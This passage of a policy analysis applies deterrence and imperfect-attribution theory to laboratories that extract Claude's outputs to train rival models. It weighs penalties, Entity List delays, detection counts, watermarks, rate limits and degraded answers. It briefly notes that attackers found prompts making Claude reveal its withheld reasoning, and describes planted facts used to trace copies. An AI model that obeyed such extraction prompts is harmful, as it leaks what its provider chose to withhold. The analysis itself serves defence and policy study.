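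This evidence about individuals may not carry over to companies. A company can ask its lawyers and accountants what a sanction would cost, so severity may matter more to it than to a teenager, who may give little thought to a prison sentence. Nagin also suggests that arrest deters partly because it damages a person's standing with family and employers, whatever the sentence. A Chinese laboratory accused by the US government may lose little standing with its customers at home, and might even gain some sympathy.

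Support from a foreign state further weakens the threat of penalties. Sun points out that Beijing controls which AI services may operate in China and can punish companies that try to leave. In April 2026, it blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had already moved its headquarters from Beijing to Singapore. A company subject to that control has good reason to worry more about Chinese regulators than American ones.

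The subsidies Sun describes are less of an obstacle to deterrence. Shenzhen's first computing vouchers were worth at most 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) per company, which is less than the queries in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba would have cost at normal prices. A large American penalty would easily outweigh them. Sun also argues that a company deterred from extraction would seek the same abilities by legal means, such as developing its own models. That would still be a success for a provider, even if it disappointed a government trying to slow down Chinese AI.

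Alibaba, at least, seems to take American penalties seriously. On 23 June, it sued in a federal court in California to be removed from a US list of Chinese military companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). Alibaba said the designation had "no basis in fact or law". The company probably would not have sued if it had nothing to lose in the United States.

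### How one suspect protects another

Becker's formula treats each offender separately. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a defender with several possible attackers. They had cyberwarfare in mind, but the model applies wherever it is hard to tell who did something:

1. One of the attackers may get an opportunity, and attacks if the gain is large enough compared with the added risk of punishment.
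2. The defender sees a signal, which may point to the right attacker, point to the wrong one, or suggest that nothing happened.
3. The defender estimates how likely each attacker is to be responsible, using both the signal and how often each one attacks. It punishes any attacker whose guilt is likely enough.

The second part of that estimate connects the attackers to each other. Suppose a provider finds a clue that is three times as likely to appear if Kestrel ran a campaign as if its rival Heron did. If Kestrel attacks at rate *k* and Heron at rate *h*, the probability that Kestrel is responsible is

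3*k* / (3*k* + *h*)

If Kestrel and Heron attack equally often, the probability that Kestrel is responsible, given the clue, is 75 per cent. If Heron starts attacking three times as often as Kestrel, it falls to 50 per cent. A government that must be at least 70 per cent sure before it punishes anyone would punish Kestrel in the first case but not in the second, although Kestrel left the same clue. Heron's additional attacks therefore make it less risky for Kestrel to attack more often.

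Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always has a single equilibrium, even though each company's attacks could encourage the other's in a spiral. Suspicion depends on how often the companies attack relative to each other. If Kestrel and Heron both double their attacks, each is as suspect as before, so neither is better protected.

A defender who always blames the same suspects encourages others to attack. Wolitzky told MIT News that a United States policy of always retaliating against Russia and China "gives North Korea and Iran impunity to engage in cyberattacks". Similarly, if investigators blamed every later campaign on the three laboratories Anthropic named in February, other laboratories could copy Claude with less risk of punishment.

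Baliga and colleagues also consider a defender that can commit in advance to a policy on punishment. It should generally promise to punish more readily than it would want to after an attack, though not necessarily when the evidence is especially ambiguous. It should aim the extra threats at the attackers who are easiest to deter, either because their attacks are easy to attribute or because they would respond most to a greater risk of punishment. These may not be the most active attackers. By that standard, Alibaba, which has American investors and operations, is a better target than a busier laboratory with no assets in the United States.

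### When better evidence weakens deterrence

The attackers in this model know how good the defender's evidence is and adjust to it. As a result, some improvements in evidence always discourage attacks, but others can encourage them. The examples in the right-hand column apply the results to extraction.

| Improvement | Effect on deterrence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting more attacks and always identifying the attacker correctly | Stronger | Searching old logs for an engineer's username |
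| Missing an attack altogether instead of finding it but suspecting the wrong party | Stronger | Setting aside a shared station's traffic instead of suspecting its best-known customer |
| Fewer false alarms | Stronger | Recognising an innocent maths evaluation |
| Detecting more attacks of every kind, with identification as good as before | Stronger | Monitoring more of the traffic |
| Detecting more attacks that are especially hard to attribute | Can be weaker | Finding campaigns inside a station's mixed traffic |
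| Refining a clue that was already strong enough to justify punishment | Can be weaker | Adding a watermark test that misses many copies |

The last row is the most surprising, and Baliga and colleagues illustrate it with a single attacker. The attacker gains a third as much from an attack as it loses from being punished, and the defender is willing to punish if it is at least 50 per cent sure that the attacker attacked. A weak clue appears after 75 per cent of attacks and 25 per cent of the time when there is no attack. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks at a quarter of its opportunities, and the defender punishes two-thirds of the time when it sees the weak clue.

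The defender then learns to recognise a perfect clue, which appears after 25 per cent of attacks. Another 50 per cent still produce only the weak clue. The weak clue is now less convincing, because a real attack might have left the perfect one. The defender punishes only a third of the time when it sees the weak clue, and the attacker takes a third of its opportunities to attack instead of a quarter.

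Watermark tests could make officials hesitate in extraction cases where they would once have acted on account metadata. A negative test of the suspect's model might discourage them from acting, even though further training can hide the mark. They could avoid this problem by deciding beforehand how much a negative result should count, based on how often the test misses real copies.

In the example for hard-to-attribute attacks, a defender punishes a country only when it is more than 75 per cent sure that the country attacked. It detects two-thirds of one country's attacks, then improves its systems and detects all of them. But the newly detected attacks look like those of a second country, whose attacks it could previously identify with certainty. The defender is no longer sure enough to punish the second country, so that country attacks more often. This makes the defender less sure about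 the first country too, until it punishes nobody and both countries attack at every opportunity.

The new detections do this damage only because they get mixed up with cases that used to be clear. A provider that finds extraction in a transfer station's traffic can avoid this by recording it as "customer unknown" and keeping it separate from cases with direct evidence, such as metadata matching a laboratory's staff.

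Baliga and colleagues find that adding a milder punishment can also weaken deterrence, because a defender who is unsure may choose it over a harsher one. Public naming could have this effect if officials published an advisory in cases where they would otherwise have imposed sanctions, but there is little sign that they would have imposed sanctions in 2026. Adding a more damaging punishment always helps deterrence in the model, but only because they assume the defender wants to punish anyone it is sure is responsible.

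### Blaming the wrong company

In 1998, while the US Defense Department was preparing for possible action against Iraq, it found that somebody was taking data from military computers. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

How sure an accuser should be depends on what a mistake would cost. If punishing the right company brings a benefit *B* and punishing the wrong one does harm *H*, punishment is worthwhile on average only if the probability of guilt is greater than

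*H* / (*B* + *H*)

If a mistaken punishment does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the accuser should be at least 75 per cent sure before punishing anyone. If it does nine times as much, the accuser should be at least 90 per cent sure. In the earlier example with six suspected laboratories, the 80 per cent probability that one of them was responsible would meet the first standard but not the second. Allowing for an unknown data supplier reduced that probability to 52 per cent, which meets neither.

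Wrongful punishment also reduces deterrence, because a company that might be punished anyway has less reason to behave well. Kestrel's decision depends on how much extraction adds to its risk. If it has a 5.4 per cent chance of punishment when it copies a model and a 2.4 per cent chance when it doesn't, extraction adds only 3 percentage points. To deter Kestrel, the penalty would then have to be 33 times the gain, instead of the 18.5 times needed if there were no risk of wrongful punishment.

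Commerce's November rule on overseas computing applies to every Chinese developer, whether or not it is accused of extraction. The rule may slow down the accused companies, but it gives them no reason to stop, since stopping would not lift the restriction.

An attacker may also frame somebody else. According to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to attack the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues find that, other things being equal, attackers prefer to imitate someone who attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. Attackers therefore have reason to imitate a laboratory that has been publicly accused on the basis of its metadata. Investigators should give less weight to a clue once they have described it publicly, because attackers can then copy it.

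### Are large campaigns easier to trace?

Rid and Buchanan, in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), argue that governments spend more time, money and political capital on finding the attacker when an attack does more damage. A large operation also gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake, and a single one can be enough to identify them. Jon Lindsay's *Tipping the Scales* (2015) argues that the frequent failure to deter small attacks is weak evidence about large ones, because defenders of valuable targets are more willing to spend resources on identifying and punishing attackers.

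Suppose each 100,000 exchanges independently carry a 1 per cent risk of identifying the laboratory behind them. The total risk would be about 1.5 per cent for a campaign of 150,000 exchanges and 94 per cent for one of 28.8 million. On these invented figures, a laboratory could run a small campaign with little risk of being identified, but not a large one.

Anthropic's record only partly fits the idea that larger campaigns are easier to trace. It named Alibaba within weeks of a very large campaign. But it also traced a DeepSeek campaign to particular researchers, even though that campaign, at just over 150,000 exchanges, was by far the smallest in its February report. The quality of a clue can evidently matter more than the number of opportunities to leave one. A laboratory can also buy answers in small lots from several contractors, so that no single operation is large.

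Governments also put less effort into responding to the kind of damage extraction causes. Rid and Buchanan observe that losses are harder to measure the more indirect and delayed they are, such as when stolen intellectual property later makes a competitor stronger. The damage is visible the same day when hackers shut down a company's computers, but nobody knows how much of a Chinese model's improvement came from Claude, which makes a costly investigation or a trade dispute harder to justify.

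### What happened after the namings of 2026?

Publicity alone sometimes changes an attacker's behaviour. After Mandiant exposed the Chinese army hacking group known as APT1 in February 2013, the group's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below its normal level until almost 160 days after the report. Rid and Buchanan also describe a Spanish-language spying operation that its operators dismantled within an hour of a security firm's report. Other groups just moved, including one that switched its servers to Hong Kong and carried on.

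The laboratories Anthropic named on 23 February don't seem to have been deterred for long. By September, Anthropic had attributed over 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July to DeepSeek, about 80 times its February total for the company. Its count for Moonshot rose from 3.4 million to 23 million. Anthropic hasn't published counts for the named companies for March and April, so outsiders could have missed a pause like APT1's.

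The White House's promise in April to act against extraction had no obvious effect either. Anthropic says Alibaba's campaign began on 22 April, the day before the White House issued its memorandum, so the promise came too late to prevent the campaign from starting. But if Anthropic is right about who ran it, Alibaba continued for another six weeks after the memorandum. According to Uren, Anthropic's letter to the senators called the campaign "brazen" because it came just weeks after the promise, although by Anthropic's own dates it had already begun.

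These counts can't show that extraction increased, because a provider counts only what it detects. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from a Washington policy group, warns that the figures are the providers' own lower bounds and cover different periods. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that the figures do not measure how common distillation is in China.

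Better detection seems to explain part of the rise in the Alibaba figures. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June and later counted 151 million from May to July, so at least 122 million of the later total were missing from the first count. If all of those came after 5 June, Alibaba averaged about 2.2 million exchanges a day for eight weeks, although its busiest day was just under 3 million. Alibaba could have sustained that rate, but it seems more likely that Anthropic later recognised some spring traffic it had missed in June.

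Anthropic could separate the two explanations by running its September detection methods on its stored logs from before February, using the same definition of a campaign and periods of the same length. It could also run secret test campaigns of known size to measure how much it catches. Suppose it counted 10 million exchanges in March and 30 million in July, and its tests showed that it detected 20 per cent of extraction in March and 60 per cent in July. The true total would have been 50 million in both months, and the whole increase in the count would be due to better detection.

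Even a corrected count would not show whether naming deterred anyone, because extraction might have grown faster without it. The obvious check is to compare companies Anthropic named with similar ones it didn't. Suppose extraction by the named companies fell from 50 million exchanges to 40 million, while extraction by the others rose from 50 million to 70 million. If extraction by the named companies would otherwise have risen to 70 million too, naming prevented 30 million exchanges.

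But the theory of imperfect attribution is a reason to distrust that result. Suspicion of the named companies may have encouraged the others. If so, naming caused some of the 20 million increase, and the comparison overstates how well naming worked. The analyst would also need counts from OpenAI and Google, since a company accused by Anthropic might switch to copying another developer's model.

Nagin describes a similar problem in early research on prisons. Crime and punishment affect each other, so a simple comparison can't show which caused which. Similarly, accusers are most likely to name companies when extraction is growing, so an analyst could easily conclude that naming makes it worse.

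### The listings that Washington shelved

The government imposed almost no penalties in 2026, so the year's record is mainly a test of accusations and threats. DeepSeek is the clearest example. In 2025, the Entity List committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the list, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Commerce only had to publish the decision, but it hadn't done so by the middle of June 2026.

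Lack of attribution can't explain the delay in listing DeepSeek. The committee knew which company it meant and thought the evidence was sufficient. It also decided before Anthropic named DeepSeek, and its reason was the company's support for China's military and intelligence services, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*. Even perfect proof of extraction would only have given officials another reason for a listing they had already agreed on.

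Many other companies were waiting alongside DeepSeek. Reuters (Freifeld, 2026) quotes a source who said that at least 75 Chinese companies in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and AI models were awaiting addition to the US Entity List. *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (Malay Mail, 2026) cites a source who said that some of the companies on hold had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland. If the government would not act on that, it was unlikely to act on model extraction.

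*Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) reports that Commerce added companies to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, Commerce would have made about seven rounds of additions between October 2025 and late June 2026, but it made none. The pause followed an October summit between Presidents Trump and Xi that eased a trade war.

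That trade war had grown partly out of an attempt to strengthen the list. The rule on listed companies' affiliates, issued in September 2025, covered an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. China retaliated, and Commerce suspended the rule after the summit.

A harsher penalty does more damage to relations with China, so Washington may use it less often. Severity and reach are therefore linked, although the simple formula treats them as independent. If tripling the penalty cut reach from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the attacker's expected penalty would fall by 40 per cent. A smaller penalty that officials were willing to impose every time might deter more, which is consistent with Nagin's evidence on certainty.

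A long pause also makes the list easier to evade, because a company that renames itself may escape it while the list isn't changing. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco Technology, listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. It later took seemingly unrelated names, and Commerce had to amend the entry in 2022 and again in 2024.

Baliga and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the defender wants to punish an attacker once it knows who was responsible. The US government knew whom it wanted to list but still held back. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) find that a defender who can't attribute attacks perfectly can sometimes deter them by signalling that it can retaliate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent tried something like this in July when he threatened the laboratories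 with sanctions. But the laboratories had read a month earlier that the government was withholding penalties it had already approved.

Rid and Buchanan warned in 2015 that attackers may stop fearing exposure if it never has serious consequences. If reach for extraction is 1 per cent, the penalty must be 185 times the gain to deter an attacker. Perfect attribution would reduce that only to 111 times the gain.

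### Making extraction less worthwhile

A provider can also discourage extraction by reducing what the attacker gains, which doesn't require identifying anyone. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals who attack internet users for money have costs and limited gains, and must expect a profit. Many technically possible attacks never become common because they wouldn't be profitable. The same reasoning applies to a laboratory considering extraction, although one with patient investors or state support might accept a loss for longer than a criminal would.

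Suppose the answers Kestrel wants are worth $28 million to it and cost $8 million to collect, which gives the $20 million gain in the earlier example. If the provider could halve the value of the answers, the gain would fall to $6 million, and the penalty needed to deter Kestrel would fall from $370 million to $111 million. Perfect attribution and doubled reach would together achieve the same reduction. If the provider also raised Kestrel's costs to $14 million, the campaign would make no profit even without a penalty.

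Halving the value would be difficult. Anthropic already withholds Claude's full reasoning, which is more useful for training, and shows customers a summary instead. But attackers found prompts that made Claude reveal its reasoning anyway, according to a Ukrainian news article, Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026). Dai and Dong planted obscure facts in the answers sent to suspicious customers, but this reduced the copy's agreement with the original by only about 6 per cent.

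Providers could also slow down suspicious accounts. The accounts in the June letter averaged 26 exchanges a day. If Anthropic had limited them to ten a day, the same 25,000 accounts would have needed 115 days instead of 45, and a laboratory might have missed its release date. But Alibaba could have kept to its schedule by adding 39,000 accounts. At $40 each, the invented price used earlier, these would have cost about $1.6 million, so a daily limit works much better where new accounts are expensive.

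Higher prices don't depend on detection, but every honest customer pays them too. They also do little against stations that use stolen keys. A provider could do more by cutting back the free credits and flat-rate subscriptions that let stations sell access so cheaply, though students and small businesses also rely on those offers.

These measures still affect innocent people, so the standard of proof should again depend on how much harm each measure does. Making an innocent programmer wait a few extra seconds does little harm, so weak evidence may be enough to justify it. Secretly giving worse answers can do more harm than a ban, because a banned customer knows to look for another service, while a doctor or engineer who receives a subtly worse answer may rely on it.

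Degraded or slower answers would be a particular problem for a company running a relay, because its own users would receive them. They would have much less effect on a laboratory that buys old logs from a transfer station, because the provider could degrade the answers in those logs only by making its service worse for everyone.
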